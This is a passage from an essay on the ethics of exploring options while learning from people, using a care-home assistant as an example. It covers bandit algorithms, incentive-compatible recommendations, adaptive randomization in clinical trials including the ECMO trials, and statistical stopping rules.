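Raghavan and colleagues also show that if people's circumstances vary enough, an algorithm that always acts on its best guess learns almost as well as any other, and the harm between groups nearly disappears. Their proof assumes small random variations in every feature that affects the payoff. In a care home, the variation might come from a resident whom a carer has to wake anyway for an early hospital appointment. The assistant could learn from her breakfast without waking anyone who could have slept. If forty residents were alike in every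 way, its best guess would always be to let them sleep, so it would never learn from a breakfast.

### Steering people by controlling what they know

Many assistants can only recommend, and people who decide for themselves would rather let others do the testing. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) shows how a platform can still get them to try unpopular options by hiding each exploratory recommendation among many that are its best guess. The method is incentive-compatible, meaning that following the recommendation is always in the person's interest, given what she knows.

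Suppose the porridge at the home is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing, so it is worth 5 on average. The eggs have a one-in-five chance of being worth 20 and are otherwise worth nothing, so they are worth 4 on average. The first resident takes the porridge because its average is higher, and the assistant sees how she likes it. If the porridge is bad, the assistant recommends eggs to the second resident. If it is good, the assistant recommends porridge nine times in ten and eggs once in ten, to find out whether they are even better.

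The second resident sees only the recommendation. When it is for eggs, there is a 91% chance that the porridge is bad, so eggs are the better bet. Overall, she can expect 6.7 if she follows the advice, compared with 5 if she ignores it and has porridge. Mansour and colleagues call such methods fair because nobody expects to do worse by following the advice than by ignoring it.

But an assistant that always recommended its best guess would give her 7. She loses the other 0.3 for the benefit of later residents. The loss comes on mornings when the assistant knows that the porridge is good but recommends the eggs, a recommendation she would refuse if she knew what it knew.

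Whether this respects her depends on what she has agreed to. Mansour and colleagues assume that people understand the policy and trust the platform to follow it. A resident who knows that one recommendation in ten may be a test, and accepts that she won't know which, is in much the same position as a patient who agrees to a placebo trial. Mansour and colleagues point out that trials also keep interim results from patients, partly to prevent bias. But real users seldom know such odds. If they believe that every recommendation is a best guess, the method works only because they are mistaken. The method also works for bad purposes, since Mansour and colleagues allow for a vendor who wants to favour expensive products. A home that used it should publish the odds and give its best guess to anyone who asks.

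The method can also need a very long start-up period when people strongly doubt the untried option. It fails if experience with the favourite can never make the alternative look better. This is the case with the forty residents, because the assistant learns nothing about breakfast from residents who sleep. Its recommendation would therefore carry no information and give none of them a reason to get up.

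### Letting preferences set the odds

In *Incorporating ethics and welfare into randomized experiments*, Narita (2021) asks participants what they want and uses the answers to set their chances of getting the treatment. Those chances can affect survival. In one brain cancer trial that Narita cites, 97% of the control group died within five years, compared with 88% of the treated patients.

The investigator predicts, usually from earlier data, how much each treatment would help each person, and asks how much each person would be willing to pay for each one. A computer then gives everyone the same imaginary budget to spend on chances of getting the treatments. A treatment costs less for people it is likely to help more. The computer adjusts the prices until demand for each treatment matches the number of places, then adds enough ordinary randomization to give everyone some chance of every treatment.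 Because the budgets are equal and imaginary, a rich participant can't outbid a poor one just by being willing to pay more for everything.

Narita proves that no other design with the same limits on places and chances could improve some people's expected results, measured by both predicted benefit and willingness to pay, without worsening others'. In a large experiment, people also have almost nothing to gain by lying about what they want. The investigator can still measure the treatment's effect without bias by comparing people who had the same chances and averaging the comparisons.

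Narita tested the design on data from Kenya, where researchers had protected randomly chosen springs from contamination and followed about 1,500 households. Diarrhoea among children in households with protected springs fell by about a quarter. When the new design set each household's chance of getting a protected spring, predicted welfare was substantially higher than under an ordinary trial, and the estimates of the effect were about as precise. This was a simulation based on estimated preferences and benefits, so it can't show how real households would have answered or fared.

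Berk Özler, an economist writing in the World Bank's *Incorporating participant welfare and ethics into RCTs*, raised two doubts about an earlier version. The design's benefits depend on predictions for individuals, which are noisy. The simulation also assigned households one by one, although the Kenyan researchers had protected whole springs.

For an assistant that is learning what people value, the larger problem is that Narita's design needs their preferences as an input. It fits best when people know what they want but it is unclear what will benefit them. The forty residents can't say whether they would enjoy breakfast, but each could say how much she would mind an unexpected knock. An assistant could start with someone who minds very little, but then most of the knocks might go to residents who mind little only because they have stopped expecting much.

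### Remedies from medical trials

Fair selection is meant to prevent that. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (Chien, Deliu and colleagues, 2022) reports that, under international guidelines, investigators should distribute burdens and benefits equitably and justify leaving any group out. Trials have often excluded women, older people and ethnic minorities without good reason. Women have more adverse drug reactions than men, yet few trials look for differences between the sexes. So a group can suffer from too little exploration as well as too much, as frail residents might if a home exempted all of them from tests.

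Compensation deals with the loss itself. The Declaration of Helsinki requires compensation and treatment for people whom research harms, while the Common Rule only requires investigators in riskier studies to tell participants whether any is available. A flat payment worth 8 would offset the first resident's expected loss, but if she prefers sleep, which is 70% likely, she would still be 12 worse off. If the home made up the full 20 whenever the knock was unwelcome, she could expect a morning worth 10, the same as the residents who follow her. The expected compensation would be 14, while the others gain 234.

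Paying people for disliking a test gives them a reason to say they disliked it, which would make their answers unreliable. A flat payment avoids this. Money can probably make up for a small loss such as a missed lie-in, but Mansour and colleagues write that it doesn't fully make up for a bad medical outcome, and that paying patients to join a trial may appeal more to poorer ones.

Payments may at least shrink over time. *Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents* (Kannan, Kearns and colleagues, 2017) models a platform that pays short-sighted landlords or lenders to treat applicants fairly. If the platform sees everything they see, the average payment per decision can shrink towards zero. Those payments protect applicants, but payments for tests should shrink in a similar way, because an assistant has less left to learn as results come in.

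Later access lets participants benefit from the result. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, sponsors and researchers should arrange before a trial for participants who still need a treatment to get it if it proves beneficial and reasonably safe. The first resident could get something similar by coming back. By the earlier calculation, two more mornings would be enough to make up for the knock. This remedy doesn't help someone who never returns or a trial participant who has died.

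An agent can avoid the sacrifice altogether by testing first on people who stand to gain. If one of the forty were staying for three mornings or more, the assistant could test on her, since she would benefit overall from the knock even if no one else did. It could also wait for a resident who has to get up anyway. If she is third in line, waiting gives a slightly higher total than waking the first resident. If she is tenth, waiting lowers the total by 40, because eight people miss a gain of 6 each and the first resident avoids a loss of 8. The home should normally accept that modest loss to avoid using anyone for the others' benefit.

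If no such resident is due, the home can ask for a volunteer and offer her something in return. If everyone refuses, all forty will sleep through a breakfast they had a 30% chance of preferring. The home should accept that loss, because each resident was entitled to keep her morning as it was.

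## Adaptive randomization: simulations and the record of real trials

A home that spreads its tests over many residents can assign each resident to an option by chance, while shifting the odds toward the option that has done better so far. If the first dozen residents dislike one way of being woken, the home can use it less often for later arrivals, but still use it sometimes in case the first dozen were unusual. Statisticians call this response-adaptive randomization. Statisticians and ethicists still disagree about how much participants gain from it, though it looks like a good compromise between protecting them and learning from them.

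### How the odds shift

William R. Thompson proposed the first such rule in 1933. It assigns each option with a probability equal to the chance, given the evidence so far, that the option is the better one. Computer scientists now call this Thompson sampling and use it for bandit problems.

Suppose a home has to wake new residents for their medicine and can use either a lamp or a knock. Each resident says at lunch whether the waking bothered her, and it counts as a success if it didn't. The assistant starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for both methods, so the chance that the lamp is better is one half. It updates that chance after each answer. For each possible success rate x, it multiplies how likely the lamp's rate is to be x, given the answers so far, by the chance that the knock's rate is below x, and then it adds up the results.

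| Result | Calculation, over x from 0 to 1 | Odds of the lamp under Thompson's rule | Damped odds, 20 residents planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | ∫ x dx | 50% | 50% |
| Lamp, didn't mind | ∫ 2x · x dx | 67% | 50.4% |
| Knock, minded | ∫ 2x(2x − x²) dx | 83% | 52.0% |
| Lamp, minded | ∫ 6x(1 − x)(2x − x²) dx | 70% | 51.6% |

Three mornings are very little evidence for odds of 70 to 30. If a good method has an unlucky start, Thompson's rule will use it so rarely that it may not get a chance to recover. Wathen and Thall (2017), in *A simulation study of outcome adaptive randomization in multi-arm clinical trials*, call this problem "stickiness". Their own earlier remedy, which produced the last column of the table, damps the odds. If r is Thompson's probability that the lamp is better, n is the number of residents so far and N is the number planned, the next resident gets the lamp with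 probability

r^c / (r^c + (1 − r)^c), where c = n/2N.

The exponent c starts at zero, which makes the odds equal whatever r is, and rises to one half by the end of the trial. If r is 0.9, the next resident's chance of getting the lamp is 63% halfway through the trial and 75% at the end.

Investigators often add two other safeguards. They assign the first participants to each treatment in equal numbers, which they call a burn-in, and they keep the probability of assignment to any treatment between set limits, such as 10% and 90%.

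Wathen and Thall compared these methods in simulated trials of a control and four new treatments. The control and three of the new treatments each worked for 20% of patients, and the fourth new treatment worked for 40%. Every trial began with ten patients on each treatment and could enrol up to 250. Equal odds identified the good treatment in 66% of trials, Thompson's rule in 44% and the damped rule in 48%. Thompson's rule gave the good treatment to 152 patients on average, but it left few patients in the control group, sometimes only the original ten, so the trial often couldn't show that the good treatment was better.

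Thompson's rule with limits of 10% and 90% identified the good treatment in 67% of trials and gave it to 127 patients on average, compared with 70 under equal odds. This was the study's best result for adaptive odds. When the five success rates instead rose in steps from 20% to 40%, the same method found the best treatment in 61% of trials, compared with 66% under equal odds.

### How much participants gain

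In 2011, Edward Korn and Boris Freidlin concluded from simulations that adaptive randomization brings participants little or no benefit. Hongjian Zhu, William Rosenberger and Feifang Hu wrote a reply but missed the journal's four-week deadline for letters. The reply appeared, with a commentary by the statistician Sofia Villar, in Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), *A historical note*.

The reply objected that Korn and Freidlin tested only one adaptive method, the damped rule, and compared it only with fixed odds of 1:1 and 2:1. It added a method by Hu and Li-Xin Zhang, which steers the trial towards a chosen ratio between the treatments. The new simulations assumed that the control treatment works for 20% of patients and the new one for 35%. Every design was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference (80% power).

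| Design | Patients needed | Expected failures in the trial | Patients on the worse treatment | Expected failures among 240 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal odds | 219 | 159 | 110 | 172 |
| Fixed 2:1 for the new treatment | 240 | 168 | 80 | 168 |
| Thall–Wathen (damped) | 218 | 152 | 69 | 166 |
| Hu–Zhang | 210 | 150 | 90 | 169 |

Zhu and colleagues report the first two columns of figures, and the other two follow from their results by simple arithmetic.

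A fair comparison has to hold power fixed, because a design can reduce failures by making the trial less likely to detect a difference between the treatments. With 219 patients, the 2:1 design would have about 153 failures, six fewer than equal odds, but it would be more likely to miss the difference because it would have fewer control patients. It needs 240 patients to restore the power, which raises its failures to 168, nine more than equal odds with 219 patients. The Hu–Zhang method has nine fewer failures than equal odds and also needs nine fewer patients.

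But counting only failures inside the trial leaves out the patients treated after it ends. If the equal-odds trial stops at 219 patients, the next 21 still need treatment, and about 14 of them will not recover even if they all get the better one. The last column adds these later patients. By that count, equal odds do worst and the damped rule does best, but the gap is only six failures in 240 patients. The 2:1 design also does fairly well, but only because it favours the treatment that happens to be better. If the new treatment had been worse, two thirds of the patients would still have received it.

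Under each design, the number of failures in a single trial typically differed from the average by about seven, as much as the average gain from the damped rule.

The Hu–Zhang method could beat equal odds on both counts because an equal split is not always the most informative one. Success-or-failure results vary most when the success rate is near 50%. A treatment with a 35% success rate therefore gives noisier results than one with a 20% rate, and giving it slightly more patients makes the trial more informative. The method's results match a rule described in *Quantifying Efficiency Gains of Innovative Designs of Two-Arm Vaccine Trials for COVID-19*, which sets the ratio of the group sizes to the square root of the ratio of their success rates. Here the rule assigns 57% of patients to the new treatment.

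This advantage can turn into a conflict between statistical power and patients' interests. If two treatments work for 70% and 90% of patients, the worse one gives noisier results, and the most informative split puts about 60% of patients on it. Villar points out that Korn and Freidlin's larger, later-stage trials fell in a range where this conflict occurs. She also lists other assumptions that influenced their verdict, including that the control treatment is never better and that trials never stop early. She concludes that no general verdict on adaptive odds can be right.

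### The ECMO trials

The most famous trial with adaptive odds treated newborns whose lungs were failing. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, or ECMO, pumps a baby's blood through a machine that adds oxygen, so the lungs can rest. Doctors at the University of Michigan had seen many very sick babies survive on it. Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues wanted proof from a randomized trial but were reluctant to withhold ECMO from half the babies (*Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, 1985).

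They assigned treatments by a method like drawing balls from an urn. The urn started with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment, and each drawn ball went back in. If a baby survived, the statisticians added a ball for the treatment the baby had received. If a baby died, they added one for the other treatment. They planned to stop after adding ten balls for either treatment.

The first baby got ECMO and survived. The second got conventional treatment and died, so three of the four balls were now for ECMO. The next eight babies were all assigned ECMO and survived, which ended the randomization. Two more babies then got ECMO and survived, bringing the totals to eleven survivors on ECMO and one death on conventional treatment.

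A result this lopsided had a fair chance of happening. Once the urn held three ECMO balls out of four, and as long as every baby on ECMO survived, the chance that the next eight would all get it was 3/4 × 4/5 × … × 10/11, or 27%. Bartlett and colleagues conceded that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. With three pairs and the same first two results, the chance would have been 8%.

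The trial settled little because one death gives almost no information about how many babies would survive on conventional treatment. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, adds that this baby was the sickest in the study. The Michigan team believed from past experience that no more than 20% of such babies survived without ECMO, but didn't publish the records. Another centre reported that all 15 of its babies had survived on a modified form of ventilation.

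The team's consent procedure was also troubling. To spare distraught families a confusing choice, they asked parents for consent only after the draw, and only if the baby had drawn ECMO, so nobody asked the parents of the baby who got conventional treatment.

Ware and doctors at two Boston hospitals thought the evidence too weak to justify using ECMO routinely. At their hospitals, 11 of 13 comparable babies had died on conventional treatment in 1982 and 1983. They designed a trial that gave each baby an equal chance of either treatment until four babies in one group had died, then gave all later babies the other treatment. Four of the ten babies on conventional treatment died, and none of the nine on ECMO did. The next 20 babies all got ECMO, and one died.

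This trial was more informative, and its most useful result may have been that 60% of babies survived on conventional treatment, when the hospitals' own records had suggested 15%. Ten babies are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference shows why comparisons with past patients had failed to persuade people. The randomized part was still small, and if ECMO had made no difference, all four deaths would have fallen in the conventional group about 5% of the time. The last 20 babies had no comparison group.

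British investigators therefore still considered the treatment's value controversial when they began a third trial, according to *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996). Clinica's *UK trial confirms validity of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO)* reports that the trial enrolled 185 babies from 55 hospitals, and that 68% survived with ECMO and 41% with conventional care. The groups were nearly equal in size, so about 30 babies died with ECMO and 54 with conventional care. A later review of four trials, cited in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease*, found survival rates of 77% with ECMO and 44% with conventional care.

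The Michigan doctors were right about ECMO, and their design probably saved some of the babies in their trial. But in *Our study 20 years on*, a look back at the British trial, Macrae and Field (2016) write that the poor quality of the two early American trials held back wider use. If the British babies on conventional care had survived at the same rate as those on ECMO, about 25 more would have lived. Nobody can say how many of them a more convincing first trial would have saved, since hospitals would also have needed the machines and staff. Still, when a trial protects its own participants but produces very little evidence, other people can be harmed later while doctors gather the evidence they still need.

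### What 65 trials reported

After the Michigan trial, investigators largely avoided adaptive odds for almost two decades. *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials* (Wilson, Julious and colleagues, 2025) found 65 trials that had planned to use them, one from 1985 and the next four from 2003. A quarter were cancer trials, and American teams led 63% of them.

Most of these trials were more cautious than the one in Michigan. Investigators planned a burn-in for 88% of them, typically covering about a fifth of the participants. About half limited the odds, most often by reserving a fixed share of places for the control group. Results usually arrived fairly quickly, with a median wait of 56 days for the main outcome.

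Wilson and colleagues conclude that adaptive odds have delivered benefits, but the evidence is thin. They found no trial that had put more people on the least effective treatment than on the most effective one, but they could make this comparison in only 14 of the 64 sets of results they examined. In most of the others the comparison didn't apply, for example because no treatment had proved effective.

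The review also found that trials enrolled 21.5% fewer participants than planned, on average. That average includes a trial that ended after recruiting four people because the disease was so rare. More importantly, over 85% of the trials combined adaptive odds with other changes, such as stopping early or dropping a treatment, which can shrink a trial even if the odds stay fixed. The review therefore can't show how much of the reduction came from adaptive odds.

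Gaps in reporting make the trials hard to judge. Nineteen of the 65 trials didn't clearly describe the statistics behind their odds, and 49 didn't explain how they would keep interim results confidential. Half of the 64 sets of results didn't show how the odds had changed over time, and only 14 clearly did.

Most analyses (53 of the 64 sets of results) also ignored changes in the participants over time. Such changes can badly mislead investigators when the odds of getting each treatment are shifting. Suppose two treatments are equally good, and the first 100 patients, split evenly, recover 40% of the time. The next 100 are healthier and recover 60% of the time, but by then the odds have shifted by luck and 80 of them get treatment A. Overall, 52% of patients on A recover and 46% on B. Investigators can avoid this error by comparing only patients from the same period, as REMAP-CAP, a large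 trial in intensive care, planned to do in 13-week blocks.

### The dispute over fairness

Donald Berry, a statistician who has designed many adaptive trials, writes in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* that Thompson wanted to avoid "sacrificing patients" to the inferior treatment. He finds it ironic that critics have called him unethical for using Thompson's idea in real trials.

Spencer Hey and Jonathan Kimmelman were among these critics. In 2015 they asked whether such trials were ethical, starting an exchange that Sim (2019) reviews in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*. They worried about efficiency, since a trial that needs more people to answer its question exposes more people to research. They also worried that patients could do better by waiting until the odds improve, which the sickest often can't do. And they expected the therapeutic misconception to be worst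 among patients who are assigned the treatment that is doing badly, because those patients assume that their doctors chose it for them.

Berry replied that groups of unequal size can sometimes make a trial more efficient, for example when investigators want to learn about both safety and benefit. Sim answered that investigators can get this advantage by fixing unequal odds in advance, so it does not justify changing the odds during the trial. Other defenders of adaptive randomization emphasize that investigators who keep the odds fixed are not using what the trial has already found about its participants' welfare.

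Scott Saxman, a clinical researcher, objected that adaptive odds treat early and late participants unequally. The early ones face even odds, while the later ones benefit from the early ones' results. In the example of the lamp and the knock, the first resident had a 50% chance of getting the method that looks better after three mornings, and the fourth has a 70% chance. Christopher Palmer had already answered this kind of objection by saying that medical progress always treats future patients better than current ones. Sim finds this answer inadequate because nobody decides when a patient falls ill, but investigators decide how a trial distributes its benefits and must justify their choice.

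The complaint is weaker if the alternative is equal odds throughout, because the first resident would have had the same 50% chance and loses nothing when the fourth gets better odds. The complaint is stronger if adaptive odds make the trial longer or less informative, because some people bear a burden they would otherwise have avoided.

Saxman and Sim both see a deeper problem for the late participants. By the end of an adaptive trial, the evidence against one treatment may be strong, yet a few people will still be assigned to it. Sim calls shifting the odds a partial response. If the evidence shows that treatment A is better, concern for the next patient seems to require giving her A, as the statistician Richard Royall argued, not just a high chance of A. If it doesn't, it's unclear why the odds should change at all. Defenders can reply that most participants get the better treatment, but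 this justifies the trial by its total results. That is collective ethics, and the main appeal of adaptive trials was supposed to be their respect for each individual.

Sim adds that an adaptive trial may need so many more participants that more of them end up on the worse treatment, even though a smaller share do. This can happen, but it didn't in the simulations by Zhu and colleagues, where the number on the worse treatment fell from 110 under equal odds to 69 under the damped rule. His point about consent is harder to answer. If the results are strong enough to change the odds, they seem strong enough to tell participants about, including those already enrolled. But telling them could reveal which treatment is ahead, lead people to drop out and bias the trial.

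London (2017), in *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation*, argues that critics such as Saxman misunderstand what the odds represent. They take odds of 70 to 30 to mean that one rational doctor is 70% sure that A is better, and that doctor should obviously prescribe A. London proposes reading the odds as the shares of informed experts who would recommend each treatment. As evidence for A accumulates, some experts who favoured B change their minds, but others need more evidence. As long as responsible experts still recommend each treatment, a doctor may give a patient either one, and so may also choose between them at random, whatever the odds.

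One objection is that the experts' opinions could be averaged, and the average would favour A. London replies that no doctor has to adopt this average, and that it can even be irrational. Learning today's temperature in Beijing may change which treatment the average favours, although every expert considers the weather irrelevant. He also thinks a profession that always converged quickly on one view would more often converge on a wrong one.

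London answers the objection that uneven odds are wrong in themselves, and he explains why a trial may continue while some experts still honestly favour B. His argument doesn't show that adaptive odds are better than equal ones, since on his view any odds would be permissible. Thompson's formula starts from the statistician's assumptions and doesn't measure expert opinion, so it may reach 95% while half the profession is still unconvinced, or stay near 70% after every expert has abandoned B. London acknowledges that someone has to decide when a minority view no longer counts as responsible medicine. Until someone does, his defence holds only while experts would still recommend the treatment that is behind.

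### Shifting odds and what people value

We can again only infer whether an assistant could use adaptive odds to learn what people value. They suit a home full of residents better than a single resident. Suppose a resident can't say whether she likes breakfast, and the assistant's credence that she prefers sleep is 0.7. Under Thompson's rule, a carer would wake her with a probability of 30% each morning until a knock settles the question. If she stays for one morning, the rule lowers that morning's expected value from 4 to 1.6, and she can gain nothing from what the assistant learns. If she stays for months, the rule leaves her 14 worse off on average than a knock on the first morning, because she waits longer for the answer. The rule doesn't factor in how long she will stay, so for one person the assistant does better to calculate the value of information directly.

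With many residents, how quickly results arrive matters most. Adaptive odds worked quickly in Michigan because doctors usually knew within days whether a baby would live. *Protocol for an automated, pragmatic, embedded, adaptive randomised controlled trial* describes an even faster trial, planned in Botswana to test reminder messages for clinic visits. The researchers expected to enrol about 1,000 children a day and update the odds every 24 hours. A care home might get one new resident a week and need eight weeks to find out whether she has settled into a routine she likes. It would assign eight residents at even odds before it had any results, and every later change in the odds would come about two months late.

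The assistant could use a quicker sign, such as whether a resident smiles when the carer comes in. Four of the trials that Wilson and colleagues reviewed also used an early sign, and some investigators worried that it might not predict the result that mattered. The worry is greater for values, because a resident can be cheerful when the carer comes in and still wish, on reflection, that people would leave her alone. If the assistant based its odds on smiles, it would quickly and confidently favour whatever makes people smile.

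Differences between residents create a problem that more data will not solve. Suppose 60% prefer the lamp and 40% prefer the knock. The lamp has the higher success rate, so over time Thompson's rule will give it to almost everybody. The chance of getting the preferred option will rise from 50% to nearly 100% for residents who prefer the lamp and fall from 50% to nearly zero for the others. Overall satisfaction improves at the minority's expense. Most residents could say which they prefer, and the home should then do as they ask.

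For those who can't say, the assistant could keep separate odds for different kinds of residents, as about a quarter of the trials in the review did for different kinds of patients. But the groups soon become very small. Das, Deliu and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing response-adaptive randomisation in stratified rare-disease trials*, planned a trial with only 20 patients for each of two types of genetic mutation. They calculate that if each patient has a 10% chance of getting a treatment, there is a 12% chance that none of the 20 will get it. They therefore convert the odds into fixed numbers of places, such as ten, eight and two, and reserve about a third of the places for the control group. A home with 20 residents could do the same, though the assistant would still learn very little from an option that only two people received.

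Preferences also drift, whereas a drug normally works about as well in March as it did in January. Thompson's rule gives last winter's answers as much weight as yesterday's. Once the odds strongly favour the lamp, the assistant will rarely knock, so it may not notice if residents come to prefer knocking in summer, when the sun wakes them before the lamp does. It could give less weight to old answers, or keep the chance of using each method at 10% or more. But with that limit, someone who stays for a year would get the method that looks worse on about 36 mornings. Drift can also distort the comparison between methods. If new residents become happier during their first month regardless of how they are woken, and the odds shift towards the lamp over the same weeks, the assistant will wrongly attribute some of that improvement to the lamp.

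London's defence of uneven odds applies only partly here. If a resident has expressed no wish, and some experienced carers would use the lamp for her while others would knock, his reasoning allows the home to choose by lottery at any odds. But he also holds that if it would be wrong to give someone a treatment outright, it is wrong to enter her in a lottery that might give it to her, however small the chance. So once a resident has shown that she doesn't want anyone to knock, her odds of a knock should be zero, even if the assistant's formula calls for at least 10%.

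## When to stop exploring

Adaptive odds reduce the number of people who get the worse option, but someone still has to decide when the comparison ends. The Michigan doctors stopped randomizing after ten babies and convinced few colleagues. The Boston doctors went on until four babies in one group had died. Investigators who stop too early may mistake luck for a real difference, but if they wait too long, they keep giving people an option despite already having good reason to think it is worse.

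### Why repeated looks mislead

Investigators usually call a difference between two treatments statistically significant if luck alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time. That 5% applies only if they test the data once. If the treatments are equally good and investigators test the results five times as patients come in, stopping at the first significant difference, they will announce a difference that doesn't exist about 14% of the time. The measured difference varies by luck as patients are added, so each test is another chance for it to be large enough to seem significant. Five separate trials would give at least one false alarm about 23% of the time. The rate is lower for five tests within one trial because each test includes the patients from earlier ones.

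In a two-page note for doctors in 1974, the statistician Klim McPherson showed that taking ten looks at accumulating data raises the rate of false alarms to nearly 20% (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025, *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*). Investigators can bring the rate back to 5% by requiring a significance level of 1.07% at each look. McPherson also urged them to fix the number and timing of the looks in advance.

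Statisticians have since worked out several such boundaries. Let Z be the difference between the treatments divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference varies by luck. With five equally spaced looks, Stuart Pocock's boundary stops the trial whenever Z is above 2.41 or below −2.41. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's boundary at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k), so it falls from 4.56 at the first look to 2.04 at the last. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives the corresponding significance levels, and each set keeps the overall rate of false alarms at 5%.

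| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0158 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.0158 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.0158 | 0.0085 |
| 4 | 0.0158 | 0.0228 |
| 5 | 0.0158 | 0.0417 |

Pocock's boundary makes it easier to stop early but harder to reach significance at the last look. If the p-value at that look is 0.03, investigators have to report that they found nothing significant, which many doctors find hard to accept. Pocock's boundary also requires a larger maximum trial. With three looks, it can require 15% more patients than a trial with a single test, while O'Brien–Fleming requires 2% more. If the treatment works as well as the investigators hoped, Pocock's trial needs 28% fewer patients on average than the single-test trial, and O'Brien–Fleming's needs 20% fewer.

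### Who looks at the results

In many trials, a data monitoring committee of independent experts reviews the interim results. In *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, a trial of stopping antibiotics, two doctors and a statistician from outside the trial review the results after 40, 100 and 200 patients. They tell the steering committee whether they recommend continuing, without revealing the results.

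Freedman thought that committees that monitor a trial's interim results reduce bias but don't excuse investigators who choose to stay ignorant of those results. His objection is strongest under theoretical equipoise, because any interim lead would then change what a doctor ought to do. Under clinical equipoise, a lead matters only once it would convince the profession, and Freedman accepts that either the committee or the investigators may judge when it has reached that point. A doctor can therefore reasonably avoid looking at the results herself if the committee will tell her then. If the committee waits longer, until the results cross a statistical boundary, some of her patients may receive a treatment that the profession would already consider inferior.

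Deciding when to speak up is partly an ethical judgment, and members of data monitoring committees have little training for it. *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials* reports interviews with 22 members from several continents. Only one had academic qualifications in ethics, and most had learned on the job.

### Three standards for stopping

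Investigators can't easily adjust a statistical boundary to suit the results, because they set it before they see any. But the 5% level is a convention that doesn't depend on how serious the disease is or how many people have it. Freedman asked whether a trial with a strong, established trend must continue out of "blind fealty to an arbitrary statistical bench mark".

Freedman would stop a trial when those who have seen the results believe that no open-minded clinician who knew the results would still favour the other treatment. This may happen long before the planned end, or for only one kind of patient. *The clinical and cost effectiveness of a conservative treatment pathway*, the protocol for a trial in children with appendicitis, uses a similar test, in which the trial's committee must report when the results are likely to convince a broad range of clinicians and change how they treat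 patients. Freedman's test is vaguer than a stopping boundary because the committee has to guess how other people would react, and he concedes that some difficult cases will remain.

In 1963, the statistician Francis Anscombe proposed counting the patients on both sides of the decision. Suppose N patients will eventually get one of two treatments. The first 2n take part in a trial, half on each treatment, and the remaining N − 2n get whichever looks better when the trial stops. If μ is the true difference between the treatments, the loss is

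n|μ| + (N − 2n)|μ| if the wrong treatment looks better, and n|μ| otherwise.

A longer trial gives more participants the worse treatment but makes a wrong choice for everyone else less likely. Chernoff and Petkau (1979), in *Sequential Medical Trials Involving Paired Data*, give Anscombe's approximate rule for when to stop the trial. Under this rule, investigators who began with no idea which treatment was better stop once the chance that the leading treatment is actually worse is at most half the share of all patients, in the trial and after it, who have already been treated.

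With 1,000 patients in all, investigators could stop after 100 if that chance were 5% or less. After 400, they could stop at 20%, because fewer patients would be left to benefit from a better answer. With 10,000 patients in all, they could stop after 100 only if the chance were 0.5% or less. Chernoff and Petkau found the rule at least 94% as efficient as the exact solution in the cases they calculated. Under the exact solution, the expected loss grows only with the square of the logarithm of N, whereas under the best fixed-size trial it grows with the square root of N.

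Anscombe's rule can stop a trial earlier or later than Freedman's. For a rare disease, it may stop a trial while experts still disagree. For a common one, it may keep patients on a treatment that no informed doctor would still choose, because under collective ethics even a tiny chance of error matters a great deal when the result will decide how millions of people are treated. According to *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited* (Jobjörnsson and Christensen, 2017), critics have often complained that the model neglects ethics, and later versions add an ethical cost or require the trial to stop before it has used a fixed share of the patients.

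The complaint is much weaker when all N "patients" are one resident's mornings, because she both bears the tests and gets the benefit. Suppose she will stay for 100 mornings, and the assistant is comparing the lamp with the knock. After ten mornings, it could stop testing if the chance that it had picked the wrong method was 5% or less.

### Trials that stopped early

Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, studied the effect of stopping a trial early because the treatment seems to be working. They compared 91 such trials with 424 trials on the same 63 questions that had not stopped early for benefit. Reviewers matched the trials without seeing the results.

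The comparison used relative risk, the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If the other trials found that a treatment prevented 20% of bad outcomes, a stopped trial would typically report that it prevented about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the other trials combined showed no statistically significant benefit.

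The gap was widest in trials that had recorded few events, such as deaths or heart attacks. The ratio was 0.37 with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 with 200 to 500, and 0.88 with more than 500. After adjusting for the number of events, Bassler and colleagues found that having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference to the gap. A stopping boundary limits how often investigators report a benefit that doesn't exist, but they can still overestimate the size of a real benefit.

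Several statisticians objected in letters published as *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010). Scott Berry, Carlin and Connor argued that a trial stops early because its results look good, so comparing stopped trials with the rest is like moving the patients who did well into the treatment group after the fact. Goodman, Donald Berry and Wittes added that averages that include the stopped trials are not meaningfully biased, and that leaving them out would introduce bias. Bassler's group replied that the stopped trials still looked too good, with a ratio of 0.85, when compared with an average that included them.

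A simulation in *Sequential methods and trial protocols* suggests that both sides are partly right. The true effect was 0.35, and investigators checked the data up to ten times, using Pocock's boundary to decide when to stop. The average estimate was 0.53 in trials that found a significant effect, so those trials did exaggerate it. The average was 0.23 in the other trials, so comparing the two groups makes the exaggeration look larger than it is. The plain average of all the trials was 0.45, because small trials that stopped early count as much as large ones. Weighting each trial by its size would bring the average back to about 0.35.

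The ethical dispute is about whom the inaccuracy harms. Bassler and colleagues argue that a monitoring committee also has obligations to future patients, who may number in the millions and need accurate figures to weigh a treatment's benefits against its harms. *Evaluation of the protective efficacy of a spatial repellent to reduce malaria*, a trial protocol from Kenya, reports that the committee to which such trials are submitted strongly recommends against stopping early for benefit because the trials are meant to demonstrate public health value.

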